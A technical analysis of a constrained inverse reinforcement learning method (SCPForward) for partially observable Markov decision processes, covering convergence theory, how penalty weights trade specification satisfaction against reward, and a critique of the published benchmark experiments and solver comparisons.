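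For those stronger properties, Djeumou and colleagues cite two theorems by Mao and colleagues and say that convergence follows "straightforwardly". The first theorem concerns limit points, which the sequence of solutions approaches again and again. There may be several, and the sequence may oscillate between them. Under a condition on the constraints, every limit point satisfies the first-order conditions of the penalized problem, meaning roughly that no small change improves the objective at a steady rate. If a limit point also satisfies the original constraints, it meets the first-order conditions of the original problem too. Mao and colleagues note that the method may end at a point that violates the original constraints even when feasible points exist. They say this is rare in practice and suggest trying another starting guess.

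A policy can satisfy the first-order conditions without being locally optimal. In the earlier example, a robot has to choose the same side at two identical doors. If both sides are equally good and the robot goes left with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where the slope is zero. SCPForward starts there because its initial policy is uniform. The program linearized there gives the same success probability of 0.5 for every $p$, so it does not favor a better policy. The routine may still leave this point, because the solver may return a different $p$ from among the tied solutions, which the verification step will then find to be better.

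A similar symmetry affects memory if the program also chooses the memory updates. Under a uniform policy, all memory states lead to the same behavior, so changing the updates gives no first-order gain.

The second theorem states that convergence is superlinear, meaning that the distance to the solution eventually shrinks by an ever larger factor per step. In a simulated drone flight around obstacles, Mao and colleagues' method needed 11 iterations, compared with about 16 for a standard nonlinear solver and about 75 for another. But Luo, Elango and Açıkmeşe (2024), in *Remarks on "Successive Convexification"*, found errors in the proofs of the original paper, which Açıkmeşe had co-written. The argument that the whole sequence converges to a single point relied on a lemma that holds only near points violating the first-order conditions, whereas a converging sequence approaches a point that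 satisfies them. The superlinear rate requires the whole sequence to converge, so it was left unproven as well.

Luo and colleagues give a new proof under stricter assumptions. They keep the result about limit points by adding the assumption that the starting objective value confines the search to a bounded region. To prove convergence to a single point, they need the solution to lie at a corner, with as many inequality constraints holding exactly as there are free decisions, a condition they call "rather strict". It can hold for a rocket whose engine is always either at full power or at its minimum, but not for a policy with an entropy term, which keeps every action possible in every state the agent visits. The Maze has 21 free action probabilities, three for each of seven readings, and the threshold is the only inequality likely to hold exactly. The superlinear rate is therefore unsupported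 for the problem that SCPForward solves.

The first theorem does not automatically apply either. It requires the constraints active at the solution to be independent, but the printed equations contain duplicates, since adding the observation constraints over all actions of a state gives $\sum_\alpha\nu = \mu$ a second time. Deleting the duplicates fixes this. Mao and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the method accepts a step only if the realized improvement is at least a fixed share of the predicted one, while SCPForward accepts any improvement. Improvements can then become too small for the method to reach a solution. In minimizing $x^2$, for example, the sequence −1.5, 1.25, −1.125 and so on improves at every step, but its terms approach −1 and 1 instead of 0. (Mao and colleagues set the required share to zero in their own simulation.) Their trust region limits the absolute size of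 a change and returns to at least a minimum size after every accepted step, so it cannot hold an action's probability at zero. A version of SCPForward with these features would be much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

Even a true local optimum can be a poor one. In the two-gate robot example, continuing the optimization with the same trust region leads to a policy that almost always uses the south gate, with $x \approx 4/9$ and a reward of about 6.67. The best policy also satisfies the threshold, and it earns 7.08 by taking the north gate with probability 5/6 and then always taking the short route.

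This matters for the outer loop, which neither theorem covers. With a weighted sum of features, the function the loop minimizes is convex in the weights even when the state is hidden, because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in $\theta$. Gradient steps of suitable size would therefore approach its minimum if SCPForward always returned the best policy. Suppose an expert follows the best policy for the two gates and the loop has already found the correct reward, including the toll of 3.5. The features of the best policy match the expert's, so the weights should not change. But SCPForward may return the policy that almost never uses the north gate. The loop then compares the expert with that policy and lowers the toll, which makes the reward incorrect.

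## How the penalty weight trades the specification against reward

The slack variable $\Gamma^{\mathrm{sp}}$ lets a policy fall short of the threshold $\lambda$, with a penalty of $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$ per unit of shortfall. The shadow price of the threshold is the reward gained per unit by which $\lambda$ is lowered. If $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$ is below the shadow price, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective violates the specification, even if another policy satisfies it.

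### The price of safety on hidden ground

The robot in the earlier example chooses between a short and a long route without seeing whether the ground is wet. If it takes the short route with probability $x$, its reward is $4+6x$ and its satisfaction probability is $0.98-0.18x$. Lowering the required satisfaction probability $\lambda$ by 0.01 lets $x$ rise by about 0.056, which adds 0.33 to the reward. The shadow price is therefore $6/0.18 \approx 33.3$.

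With $\lambda = 0.9$ and no entropy term, the penalized objective is

$$4 + 6x - \beta^{\mathrm{sp}}\max\{0,\ 0.18x - 0.08\}.$$

Up to $x = 4/9$ there is no penalty, and the objective rises with slope 6. Beyond that point the slope is $6 - 0.18\,\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$, which is positive for every weight below 33.3. The best policies are:

| $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$ | $x$ | satisfaction | reward | penalty | objective |
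|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.80 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 50 | 4/9 | 0.90 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| 1000 | 4/9 | 0.90 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |

The robot's behavior changes only when the penalty weight crosses 33.3. Raising the weight from 10 to 30 has no effect, and neither does raising it from 50 to 1000. At exactly 33.3, every $x$ between 4/9 and 1 gives the same objective. A designer who wants slightly more safety therefore has to change $\lambda$ instead of the weight.

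The penalty weight needed to enforce the specification depends on what the robot can see. If it can tell wet ground from dry, it gives up the short route only where that route is dangerous, and the weight must exceed $6/0.38 \approx 15.8$. A weight of 20 is then enough, but it fails when the ground is hidden. So a weight tuned on the fully visible model may be too small for the POMDP.

This penalty can produce a policy that meets $\lambda$ exactly because it is zero once the policy reaches that threshold. If the objective penalized every failure instead, its slope would be the same for all $x$, and as the weight changed, the solution would jump from $x=1$ to $x=0$ without stopping at 4/9. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, makes the broader point that there may be no fixed coefficient that yields the constrained optimum. In one of its experiments,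 a sweep of coefficients over six orders of magnitude never hit the 70% target.

If the penalty is instead smooth, such as $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$ times the square of the route robot's shortfall, the best shortfall is about $16.7/\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$ (for weights above 167), so even a weight of 1000 leaves the satisfaction probability at 0.883. *CSPO* (2026) notes in a review of penalty methods for constrained reinforcement learning that smooth penalties typically enforce a constraint exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. Some penalties with a kink, like the one on $\Gamma^{\mathrm{sp}}$, can enforce it exactly with a finite weight.

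### What the entropy term changes

The objective of Djeumou and colleagues also contains entropy, which smooths the switch. Adding $-x\log x-(1-x)\log(1-x)$ to the example gives

$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(6-0.18\,\beta^{\mathrm{sp}})}}$$

as long as this is above 4/9. The satisfaction probability is now 0.803 at a weight of 10, 0.815 at 20, 0.864 at 30 and 0.890 at 33.3. It reaches 0.9 at about 34.6 and stays there for larger weights. The required weight is slightly higher than before because entropy favors an even mix, and 4/9 is below one half.

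The size of the rewards affects how gradual this change is. If every reward is ten times larger, the same rise from 0.803 to 0.9 happens between weights of about 310 and 335, which is again close to a sudden switch.

The switch remains within each linear program that SCPForward solves. The linearized entropy gives each action a fixed bonus, so the solution is still at a corner, either at the threshold or at the edge of the trust region. The entropy term smooths the switch only over several iterations, as the bonuses change with the policy.

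### The published settings

Djeumou and colleagues ran their experiments with $\beta = 1000$, $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}} = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, so a shortfall of one percentage point adds a penalty of 0.1. Since the shortfall can't exceed $\lambda$, a policy that never satisfies a specification with $\lambda = 0.98$ receives a penalty of only 9.8. The rewards in their benchmark table range from about 10 in Avoid, where the agent must get past two moving players, to about 97 in Evade, where it must reach a destination before a faster player intercepts it. Discounting barely reduces these rewards, since a reward received after 100 steps still counts at 90% of its value.

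A weight of 10 is a small penalty. It enforces the threshold only where lowering the probability of satisfying the specification by one percentage point gains less than 0.1 in reward, which is about 1% of the total reward in Avoid and 0.1% in Evade.

The learned policies may still have satisfied their specifications. Djeumou and colleagues do not report shadow prices, and the shadow price is zero wherever the best policy for the reward already satisfies the specification. This is probably the case in several of the benchmarks. The reward in Evade includes a large penalty for being intercepted, and Djeumou and colleagues remark that the reward features can encode the specification perfectly in both Evade and Intercept.

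In a more informative test on the Maze, Djeumou and colleagues dropped the demonstrations and kept only the rule "always avoid the bad cells" and a penalty on time. The objective then contained no reward for the exit and no separate reward penalty for bad cells. The resulting policy still earned 47.83 under the true reward, the best possible in the POMDP. So avoiding bad cells and leaving quickly barely conflict in the Maze, and the penalty for breaking the rule was large enough to keep the policy from using bad cells as a shortcut.

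The range from 10 to 97 also applies to the true rewards. The reward weights change while the agent is learning, and the shadow price changes with them. For the two-route robot whose expert takes the short route 70% of the time, the outer loop settles at a reward weight of $\theta \approx 0.85 + 0.18\,\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$. Raising the penalty weight from 10 to 50 raises $\theta$ from 2.65 to 9.85 but leaves the final policy and its shortfall unchanged, so no finite penalty weight makes the policy meet the threshold here.

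### A bound from a known safe policy

For a fixed reward, a designer can often bound the shadow price without knowing its exact value. Let $V(\lambda)$ be the best reward among policies that satisfy the rule with probability at least $\lambda$, and let $p$ be the shadow price at the chosen threshold. When the linear program for visible states applies, $V$ is concave, because mixing the visitation counts of two policies gives the counts of a third. Each equal increase in $\lambda$ therefore lowers $V$ by at least as much as the one before.

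Now take any policy with reward $r$ and satisfaction probability $s > \lambda$. Concavity gives

$$r \le V(s) \le V(\lambda) - p\,(s-\lambda), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \frac{V(\lambda)-r}{s-\lambda}.$$

In the hidden-ground example, $V$ is a straight line, so the bound also applies. Always taking the long route earns 4 and succeeds with probability 0.98, while the best compliant policy earns 6.67. The bound is $2.67/0.08 \approx 33.3$, exactly the price. Before solving the problem, one doesn't know the 6.67, but any larger number can replace it. The best reward without a rule is 10, which gives $6/0.08 = 75$. That is more than twice the necessary weight, but it is available in advance. (With entropy in the objective, $r$ and $V$ have to include it.)

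The denominator is the known policy's safety margin, and when it is close to zero, the necessary weight can become very large. Suppose a third, very slow route has a reward of 0 and a success probability of 0.981. Splitting the runs evenly between the long route and the slow one meets a threshold of 0.9805. Switching from the long route to the slow one loses 4 in reward and adds 0.001 to the success probability, a rate of 4,000 units of reward per unit of probability.

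With no margin, the entropy term can prevent any finite penalty weight from fully enforcing the specification. If $\lambda = 0.98$ and there are only the two original routes, the robot must never take the short one, but the entropy term keeps the probability of taking it above zero at every finite weight. The shortfall is about 0.0085 at a weight of 50 and about one in a million at 100.

If the threshold $\lambda$ is higher than any policy can reach, slack remains at every weight. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and a weight above 33.3, the route robot always takes the long route, succeeds with probability 0.98, and is penalized for the missing 0.01. A larger weight increases the penalty without changing the policy. Leftover slack can therefore mean that the weight is too small or that the threshold is impossible to meet. In a nonconvex problem, it can also mean that the search stopped at a poor local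 optimum.

### A different starting distribution

The price also depends on where runs begin. Let $w$ be the probability that the hidden ground is wet. The short route succeeds with probability $1-0.4w$ and the long one with 0.98, so as long as the rule restricts the robot, the price is

$$\frac{6}{0.4w - 0.02}.$$

The penalty weight at which the robot switches to the long route depends on the fraction $w$ of the ground that is wet. It is 20 for $w = 0.8$, 33.3 for $w = 0.5$ and 60 for $w = 0.3$. The weight rises as $w$ falls because switching then prevents fewer failures. Once $w$ is 0.25 or less, the short route alone meets the threshold, so the specification no longer restricts the robot. A weight of 50 is therefore large enough to meet the threshold when half the ground is wet, but not when only 30% is wet. In that case the robot always takes the short route and succeeds with probability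 0.88, just below the threshold.

Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study this dependence for visible states. They use the dual linear program, whose unknowns are the shadow price $p$ and a value $W(s)$ for each starting state. In that program, the starting distribution appears only in the objective and not in the constraints. A solution computed for one start therefore remains feasible for any other, and every feasible dual solution gives an upper bound. For a new starting distribution $\mu_1$ and a threshold lowered by $\delta$, the best reward is at most

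$$\sum_s \mu_1(s)\,W(s) - p\,(\lambda-\delta).$$

If the start stays the same, this says that lowering the threshold by $\delta$ gains at most $p\,\delta$.

For the robot that can see the ground, solving the dual at $w=0.5$ gives $p \approx 15.8$, $W(\text{dry}) \approx 25.8$ and $W(\text{wet}) \approx 19.5$. With these values, the formula bounds the reward by 7.16 when the ground is wet 70% of the time, which is the true optimum. When it is wet 20% of the time, the bound is 10.3, while the true optimum is 10 and the optimal $p$ has dropped to zero. In tests on 100 random models with 100 states each, Tercan and Ozay found that the median gap between this bound and the true optimum stayed below 0.3% even for distant starting distributions.

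Their second example is a pendulum that hangs in water when it points down. A controller has to balance it upright while limiting both time under water and energy use. The best policy for starts near the top used excessive torque elsewhere and broke the energy limit from most other starting distributions. It still met the limit for starts near the top because the limit applies to the average over runs, and those runs seldom reach the states where it used excessive torque. A satisfaction threshold also applies to an average over runs, so a policy that meets a threshold of 0.9 for the modeled start may miss it for another, whatever the penalty weight.

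### Exact penalties, and why one controller is harder

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the penalized problem the same solutions as the constrained problem. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that every weight above the shadow price does this when the problem maximizes a concave objective under a convex constraint and some point satisfies the constraint strictly. A fully observable problem whose reward and rule share one set of counts meets these conditions.

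SCPForward's problem is not convex, so the local result that Mao and colleagues use for successive convexification applies. Each constraint has a multiplier, and the threshold's multiplier is the shadow price. If each penalty weight exceeds the absolute value of its multiplier, a solution of the constrained problem also meets the first-order conditions of the penalized one. Luo and colleagues corrected this statement, which holds for local optima but not for every point that meets the first-order conditions.

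The converse holds only for points that satisfy the original constraints, and no weight guarantees that a point will satisfy them. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the multipliers. Mao and colleagues chose "sufficiently" large constants, which worked well in practice. As an alternative, they suggest using the dual values of the previous subproblem to adjust the weights.

For a single controller on a POMDP, the shadow price can be badly misleading. For example, suppose the robot at two identical doors earns 4 for choosing left twice, which satisfies the rule with probability 1. Choosing right twice earns 10 but satisfies the rule with probability 0.8, and mixing sides earns nothing and never satisfies it. The threshold for the probability of satisfying the rule is 0.9.

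A memoryless robot goes left with some probability $q$ at each door. It meets the threshold when $q \ge 0.948$, and the best choice in that range is $q = 1$, with a reward of 4 and a satisfaction probability of 1. Lowering the threshold slightly does not increase the best reward, so the shadow price is zero. But always going right gives $10 - 0.1\,\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$ after the penalty, which is more than 4 for every weight below 60, so the weight must be at least 60. The bound from a safe policy is also too low, because always going left is a safe policy and gives a bound of $(4-4)/0.1 = 0$.

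This happens because a memoryless robot can't average the two good policies. Setting $q = 0.5$ makes it choose different sides half the time, which lowers the satisfaction probability to 0.45. A robot that flips a coin once, before the first door, and remembers the result can average them, so it satisfies the rule with probability 0.9 and earns 7. If such mixtures are allowed, the best reward is again a concave function of the threshold, the shadow price is 30, and any weight above 30 is enough.

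*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when states are visible and no reward-maximizing policy is feasible, every best feasible policy meets the limit exactly. The proof mixes a policy strictly within the limit with one that earns more but breaks it. A small enough share of the second raises the reward and keeps the mixture feasible, so the first policy wasn't optimal. With visible states, a satisfaction probability clearly above $\lambda$ at the optimum therefore shows that the rule did not reduce the reward. The memoryless robot at the doors is a counterexample for hidden states. Its best compliant policy satisfies the rule with probability 1, far above the threshold, but the rule reduces its reward from 10 to 4. Fan and colleagues note that their result extends only to policy classes that can represent near-optimal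 policies.

A local search can also get stuck at "always right", which is a local optimum of the penalized objective at every weight because turning left slightly more often reduces both the reward and the satisfaction probability. Such false optima can occur outside the feasible region when a problem lacks certain regularity conditions (*Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems*, 2026). A search in small steps from $q = 0.5$ ends at "always left" if the weight is above 30. From $q = 0.4$, it ends at "always right" at any weight, and a larger weight only pushes it there more strongly.

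### Choosing a weight in practice

The simplest option is to choose a weight that is certainly large enough, but this slows the search. In the example with two gates, SCPForward accepted a first step that missed the threshold by 0.0017, because the penalty weight was only 100. With any weight above 650, the penalty would exceed the gain in reward, so SCPForward would reject the step, shrink the trust region and need more, smaller steps. *CSPO* adds that in deep reinforcement learning, where an algorithm estimates gradients from samples, large coefficients increase the noise and can make policies overly cautious. *Self-Adaptive Ising Machines for Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for hardware that searches over discrete choices. Below a critical weight, the solutions violate the constraints, and at large weights the search gets stuck in local minima.

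The weights $\beta$ and $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$ also have to stay in proportion. If the objective penalizes absolute values, using the slack $k^{\mathrm{sp}}$ to move one unit of undiscounted counts from one action to another adds $2\beta = 2000$ to the penalty and can raise the apparent satisfaction probability by at most 1. Such false improvements can't improve the objective while $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$ is below 2000. By this estimate, Djeumou and colleagues could have raised $\beta^{\mathrm{sp}}$ from 10 to several hundred without changing $\beta$. Much larger values would require raising $\beta$ too, and coefficients of very different sizes make a linear program harder to solve accurately.

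Raising the weight in stages avoids some of this. The designer solves the problem with a low weight, then multiplies the weight by a constant and solves again until the shortfall disappears. Each stage starts from the previous policy, which saves time but can also trap the search. At the two doors, a first stage with a weight of 10 leads from $q=0.5$ to "always right", and no later increase changes that policy. Starting with a weight of 40 leads to "always left". Even without a trap, a low first weight may make the safe action rare. With entropy and a weight of 10, the two-route robot takes the long route only 1.5% of the time. If the trust region stayed at its initial 1%, it would take about 365 steps to raise that to the required 56%.

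A third option is to treat the weight as a multiplier, as primal-dual planners do. After each solution, the weight rises in proportion to the shortfall below the satisfaction threshold, or falls if the policy is safer than necessary. The objective now also credits satisfaction above the threshold. The designer chooses a step size instead of a fixed weight. *Position* argues that this choice is easier because a poor step size only worsens the solution, while a poor coefficient changes which problem is solved. In its comparison, the multiplier method reached 84% accuracy at the required constraint level, and the closest fixed coefficient reached 74%.

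On the hidden-ground example without entropy, the multiplier settles near 33.3, but the policy keeps jumping between the two routes. It takes the short route in 4/9 of the rounds, so the average over rounds is the right policy, although no single round produces it. Adding entropy stops the jumping if the steps are small enough. In the two-door example, the rounds alternate between "always left" and "always right", and averaging their action probabilities gives a memoryless policy that mostly fails. The multiplier's value is correct for a robot that chooses a side by coin flip and remembers the choice, but a robot without memory can't do this.

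The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty on the violation to the multiplier term, which can stabilize the updates. *Successive Convexification with Feasibility Guarantee via Augmented Lagrangian* (2023) adds this penalty to the scheme of Mao and colleagues. Under its conditions, the multipliers converge linearly if the penalty weight stays bounded and superlinearly if it grows without limit. These rates count multiplier updates, not the convex programs solved between them. *Auto-tuned Primal-dual Successive Convexification for Hypersonic Reentry Guidance* (2024) adjusts both the multipliers and the penalty weights automatically, aiming to reduce the slack to a preset tolerance. SCPForward could adopt either scheme, since both start from the same kind of linearized program with slack. Fan and colleagues do not learn a multiplier. Their update removes the part of the reward gradient that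 would change the cost, then adds a term that moves the cost toward its limit from above or below. On a simulated navigation task, this earned more reward and kept closer to the limit than the methods they compared it with.

The best compliant policy often lies exactly on the threshold $\lambda$, so a small error can put it below. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.91 when the specification requires 0.9 protects against errors like the 0.0017 at the two gates, but it lowers the reward by 0.33 on the hidden-ground example. Tightening $\lambda$ doesn't make up for a penalty weight that is too small. With a weight of 10 and a threshold of 0.95, the two-route robot still always takes the short route and succeeds with probability 0.8.

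Whatever the weight, the designer can check the satisfaction probability at the end, since the verification step has already computed it. SCPForward could also record the best policy so far that meets $\lambda$ and return it. The search could still pass through policies that fall slightly short, such as the one at the two gates with 0.898, but would return the next one, with 0.901.

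## Experiments on benchmark problems

Djeumou and colleagues tested their method on six grid problems. Five of them, all except the Maze, come from Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, who used them to search for policies that reach a goal and avoid danger with probability 1. Djeumou and colleagues adapted the models and gave each problem one LTL rule and one threshold:

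| Problem | Task | What the agent can observe | Rule | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | leave quickly | walls around its cell | always avoid the bad cells | 0.9 |
| Rocks | collect a valuable rock but no dangerous one, then leave | exit or dangerous rock in its own cell; noisy readings of neighboring cells | eventually reach an exit | 0.995 |
| Obstacle | find the exit among five fixed obstacles | whether its own cell is an obstacle or an exit | no collision until the exit | 0.9 |
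| Avoid | get past two patrolling players to the exit | players within a fixed radius, after a scan | no detection until the exit | 0.98 |
| Evade | reach a destination before a faster player intercepts it | the player within a fixed radius, after a scan | eventually reach the destination | 0.98 |
| Intercept | catch a player before it leaves the grid | the player within a fixed radius, after a scan; a central corridor at all times | eventually catch the player | 0.98 |

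Only the Maze has a pure safety rule. The rules for Rocks, Evade and Intercept contain only a goal. Those for Obstacle and Avoid combine a prohibition with a goal, because "until" requires the agent to reach the exit eventually. The Rocks rule does not mention rocks, so an agent that walks straight to the exit satisfies it.

The thresholds are probably not demanding. In the original versions of the five problems, Junges, Jansen and Seshia found policies that reach the goal and avoid danger with probability 1. These policies needed no memory in Evade and Avoid, but the smallest controllers they found for Obstacle had five or six memory states, so a memoryless policy may fall short there.

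### Learners, experts and a baseline

Each learner received ten demonstrations from one of two experts. The full-sight expert observes the true state and follows an optimal policy for the visible model. The partial-sight expert has the learner's sensors and follows a locally optimal controller with 15 memory states. The learner always has partial sight, has one or ten memory states, and learns with or without the rule. With the two experts, this gives eight combinations for each problem. Djeumou and colleagues scored the learned policies by the true reward, which the learner never receives. In the Maze, they averaged each score over 1,000 runs.

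Their baseline is a variant of GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a 2016 method that trains a policy against a classifier distinguishing the learner's behavior from the expert's. The variant solves the convex forward problem for the visible model, without the rule. It then applies the resulting policy to the POMDP using a belief estimated from the readings. Djeumou and colleagues point out that this could give the baseline a significant advantage, since its policy is optimal when the state is visible.

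The baseline is also at a disadvantage because a policy computed for visible states gains nothing by gathering information. In Evade, for example, a scan slightly reduces the reward and reveals nothing to an agent that already sees the other player. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against imitation methods designed for hidden states. Djeumou and colleagues did not test the closest earlier method, by Choi and Kim, which depends on a separate POMDP solver.

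### Learning in the Maze

In the Maze, the full-sight expert earned an average reward of 48.22, less than 1% more than the partial-sight expert's 47.83. But without the rule, a memoryless learner earned 57% less reward when trained on the full-sight expert's demonstrations than on the partial-sight expert's, and a learner with ten memory states earned 18% less. With the rule, the choice of expert made almost no difference.

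Since sight itself helps so little, most of the 57% must come from the demonstrations' failure to teach the learner how to work out which branch the robot is in. Memory lets the learner behave differently in different branches, which is consistent with the smaller loss.

The GAIL variant did better than the memoryless learners without the rule and worse than all the others. This is unsurprising because the variant has a belief and can therefore use the whole history of readings.

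The size of the rule's benefit in the full-sight runs is hard to interpret. No policy with the learner's sensors can earn more than 47.83, so the mismatch with an expert who earns 48.22 never disappears, and the reward weights keep growing for as long as the outer loop runs with a fixed step size. The penalty weight for missing the threshold stays at 10, so it matters less and less relative to them. How much the rule helps may therefore depend on when the loop stops, but Djeumou and colleagues list neither the number of rounds nor the step size among their settings.

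Djeumou and colleagues call the plotted results "representative" but do not report how much the results vary between sets of ten demonstrations. Averaging over 1,000 runs averages out the randomness in executing a policy, but not the effect of which demonstrations the learner received.

### The other five problems

The rule made the largest difference in Avoid, where the agent learned an optimal policy with it. Without it, the learned policy keeps the agent still until a player comes close, so the agent is penalized for every step and never leaves. The cause is more likely the reward that the outer loop inferred from the demonstrations than the search for a policy, since SCPForward does as well as the best competing solver on small versions of Avoid when it has the true reward. The rule compensates for this reward by specifying the goal.

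In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents learned by trial and error on problems from the same family. In Avoid, even with the true reward, they settled in a corner that the other players cannot reach. They earned −100 on average, although the best policy earns 991.

In Rocks and Obstacle, as in the Maze, the rule reduced the loss caused by learning from an expert that sees the full state, and memory raised the reward. Djeumou and colleagues give these results only as plots.

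In Evade, the choice of expert made little difference because the best policy for visible states performs about as well as the best memoryless policy. The rule still raised the reward and made the results less variable. Since the reward features can already express the rule perfectly, it may help by offsetting the entropy term instead. Requiring the agent to reach the destination with probability 0.98 leaves less room for random moves.

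The rule did not improve the reward in Intercept. Memoryless policies are already optimal there, and the reward features can again express the rule.

### Fewer demonstrations, or none

Djeumou and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from the expert with partial observability, for learners with one and with five memory states. Learners given the temporal-logic specification earned more reward than learners without it, and the gap was wider when there were fewer demonstrations.

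They then removed the demonstrations from the Maze altogether:

| Objective and rule, without demonstrations | Result under the true reward |
|---|---|
| avoid the bad cells, probability at least 0.9 | mostly stays put; clearly suboptimal |
| the same, plus the true time penalty | 47.83 |
| eventually reach the exit, probability at least 0.95 | 28.63 |
| the same, plus the true time penalty | the POMDP optimum again |

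The specification "eventually reach the exit" has no deadline, and the entropy term favors wandering on the way. The resulting policy reaches the exit, but its reward is 40% below the optimum. Adding a time penalty corrects this under either rule.

These runs change how the data-efficiency result should be interpreted. A designer who knows the rule and the right time penalty can solve the Maze without an expert, so the learners given the rule had most of the solution before they saw any demonstrations. Those learners still had to learn the weight of the time penalty, which these runs took from the true reward.

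The score of 47.83 is also higher than SCPForward's scores with the complete true reward, which were 39.24 without memory and 46.32 with ten memory states. Djeumou and colleagues do not state how much memory the runs without demonstrations used. If they used ten or fewer states, the search reached a better local optimum with the rule than with the true reward.

The rule also made learning faster. In the Maze, the algorithm converged in an eighth of the iterations but about a third of the time, so each iteration took roughly 2.7 times as long. The rule adds its own counts and slack variables, which nearly double the number of unknowns in the linear program, from 154 to 281 for the Maze as drawn, with one memory state.

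### Information or enforcement

The rule gives the learner information that the demonstrations may lack and restricts which policies the learner should choose. Every comparison between learners with and without the rule changes both, so the Avoid result, for instance, might come entirely from telling the learner that it has to reach the exit.

Separating the effect of the constraint from that of the extra information would require a baseline that receives the same information through its reward. In the Maze, this could be a learner without the rule but with a fixed extra penalty of 10 for entering a bad cell. While the satisfaction probability is below 0.9, the slack penalty has almost the same effect as this fixed penalty. Once the policy meets the threshold, the slack penalty disappears but the reward penalty remains. Neither paper includes such a baseline, so the results do not show that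 the constraint works better than a well-chosen penalty.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* provides the closest evidence. A shield blocks actions after which the agent could no longer be sure of staying safe. The experiments compared shields with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. Shaping made learning faster, but it could lower the final reward and seemed to encourage risky exploration when there was no shield. Adding a shield raised the reward with or without shaping. These results favor constraints over rewards, although the shaped rewards did not contain the same information as the shield.

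A more basic gap is that Djeumou and colleagues do not report the satisfaction probability of any learned policy in either paper, so readers cannot compare it with the required threshold. They report only rewards and computing times, although the verification step computes this probability for every policy it checks. Their conclusion that the learned policies "satisfy the task" therefore lacks the most direct evidence.

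Average reward is a poor substitute for the probability of satisfying the specification. Suppose that catching the player in Intercept is worth about 20 and the threshold is 0.98. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.96 fails twice as often as the threshold allows, but its average reward is only about 0.4 lower than that of a policy that just meets the threshold, which is hard to see on a plot.

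The shielding experiments show how to report safety violations during and after training. Without a shield, one learning algorithm broke the rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes across six problems, and committed another 1,023 violations after training. With a shield, it committed none in either phase. When the experimenters withdrew the shield gradually during training, they counted 27 violations during learning and 5 afterwards, compared with 1,867 and 502 when they removed it abruptly.

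The benchmark experiments also lack a real conflict between the rule and the expert. Both experts optimize the true reward, which already favors reaching the goal and penalizes danger, and neither was chosen to break the rule. Djeumou and colleagues used a single threshold for each problem. The experiments therefore cannot show how much reward the method loses as $\lambda$ rises, or whether it would enforce the rule when the expert is reckless.

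### Speed compared with other solvers

A separate comparison gave SCPForward the true reward and measured how quickly it found a good policy. The main competitor was SARSOP, a 2008 solver that estimates the value of acting from a selected set of beliefs. Each solver ran for at most one hour on a desktop computer. SARSOP does not accept LTL rules, so the comparison covers only rewards. In the table, "slip" is the probability that a move goes wrong. SCPForward uses one memory state unless the table gives another number.

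| Problem | States | Readings | SCPForward reward | SCPForward time (s) | SARSOP reward | SARSOP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 17 | 11 | 39.24 | 0.1 | 47.83 | 0.24 |
| Maze, 10 memory states | 161 | 101 | 46.32 | 2.04 | – | – |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 102 | 5 | 19.71 | 8.79 | 19.8 | 0.02 |
| Rocks | 550 | 67 | 19.68 | 12.2 | 19.83 | 0.05 |
| Intercept, no slip | 1,321 | 1,025 | 19.83 | 10.28 | 19.83 | 13.71 |
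| Intercept, slip 0.1 | 1,321 | 1,025 | 19.81 | 13.18 | 19.81 | 81.19 |
| Avoid, no slip | 2,241 | 1,956 | 9.86 | 34.74 | 9.86 | 9.19 |
| Avoid, slip 0.1 | 2,241 | 1,956 | 9.86 | 14.63 | 9.86 | 210.47 |
| Evade, slip 0.1 | 2,081 | 1,089 | 96.79 | 26.25 | 95.28 | 3,600 |
| Avoid, large | 19,797 | 3,164 | 9.72 | 3,503 | none | – |
| Evade, large | 36,361 | 18,383 | 94.97 | 3,600 | none | – |

On the small problems, SARSOP earns slightly higher rewards than SCPForward and is much faster, by a factor of about 440 on Obstacle and 240 on Rocks. Extra memory narrows the reward gap but makes SCPForward slower. With five memory states, its reward on Rocks rises to 19.82 and its time to 98 seconds.

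SCPForward does better on the large problems. It returned policies for Avoid (19,797 states) and Evade (36,361 states), while SARSOP found none within an hour. SCPForward needed nearly the whole hour for Avoid and all of it for Evade. The table gives no competing solution or upper bound for these two problems, so readers cannot judge how good the policies are. The linear program for visible states would have provided an upper bound.

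Djeumou and colleagues illustrate the difference in scaling with Intercept, where adding slips raises the number of transitions from 5,021 to 7,041. They write that SARSOP's time increases by 516%, but the times in their table rise from 13.71 to 81.19 seconds, an increase of 492%. SCPForward's time increases by 28%. The comparison tests the effect of noise more than of size, since the numbers of states and readings stay the same. In Avoid, adding slips makes SARSOP 23 times slower and SCPForward more than twice as fast.

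The number of states alone does not explain why SARSOP is slow on some problems. When Obstacle grows from 102 to 627 states, SARSOP's time rises only from 0.02 to 0.1 seconds, while SCPForward's rises from 8.79 to 14.22 seconds. Both sizes of Obstacle have five different readings, whereas the problems that slow SARSOP down have a thousand or more.

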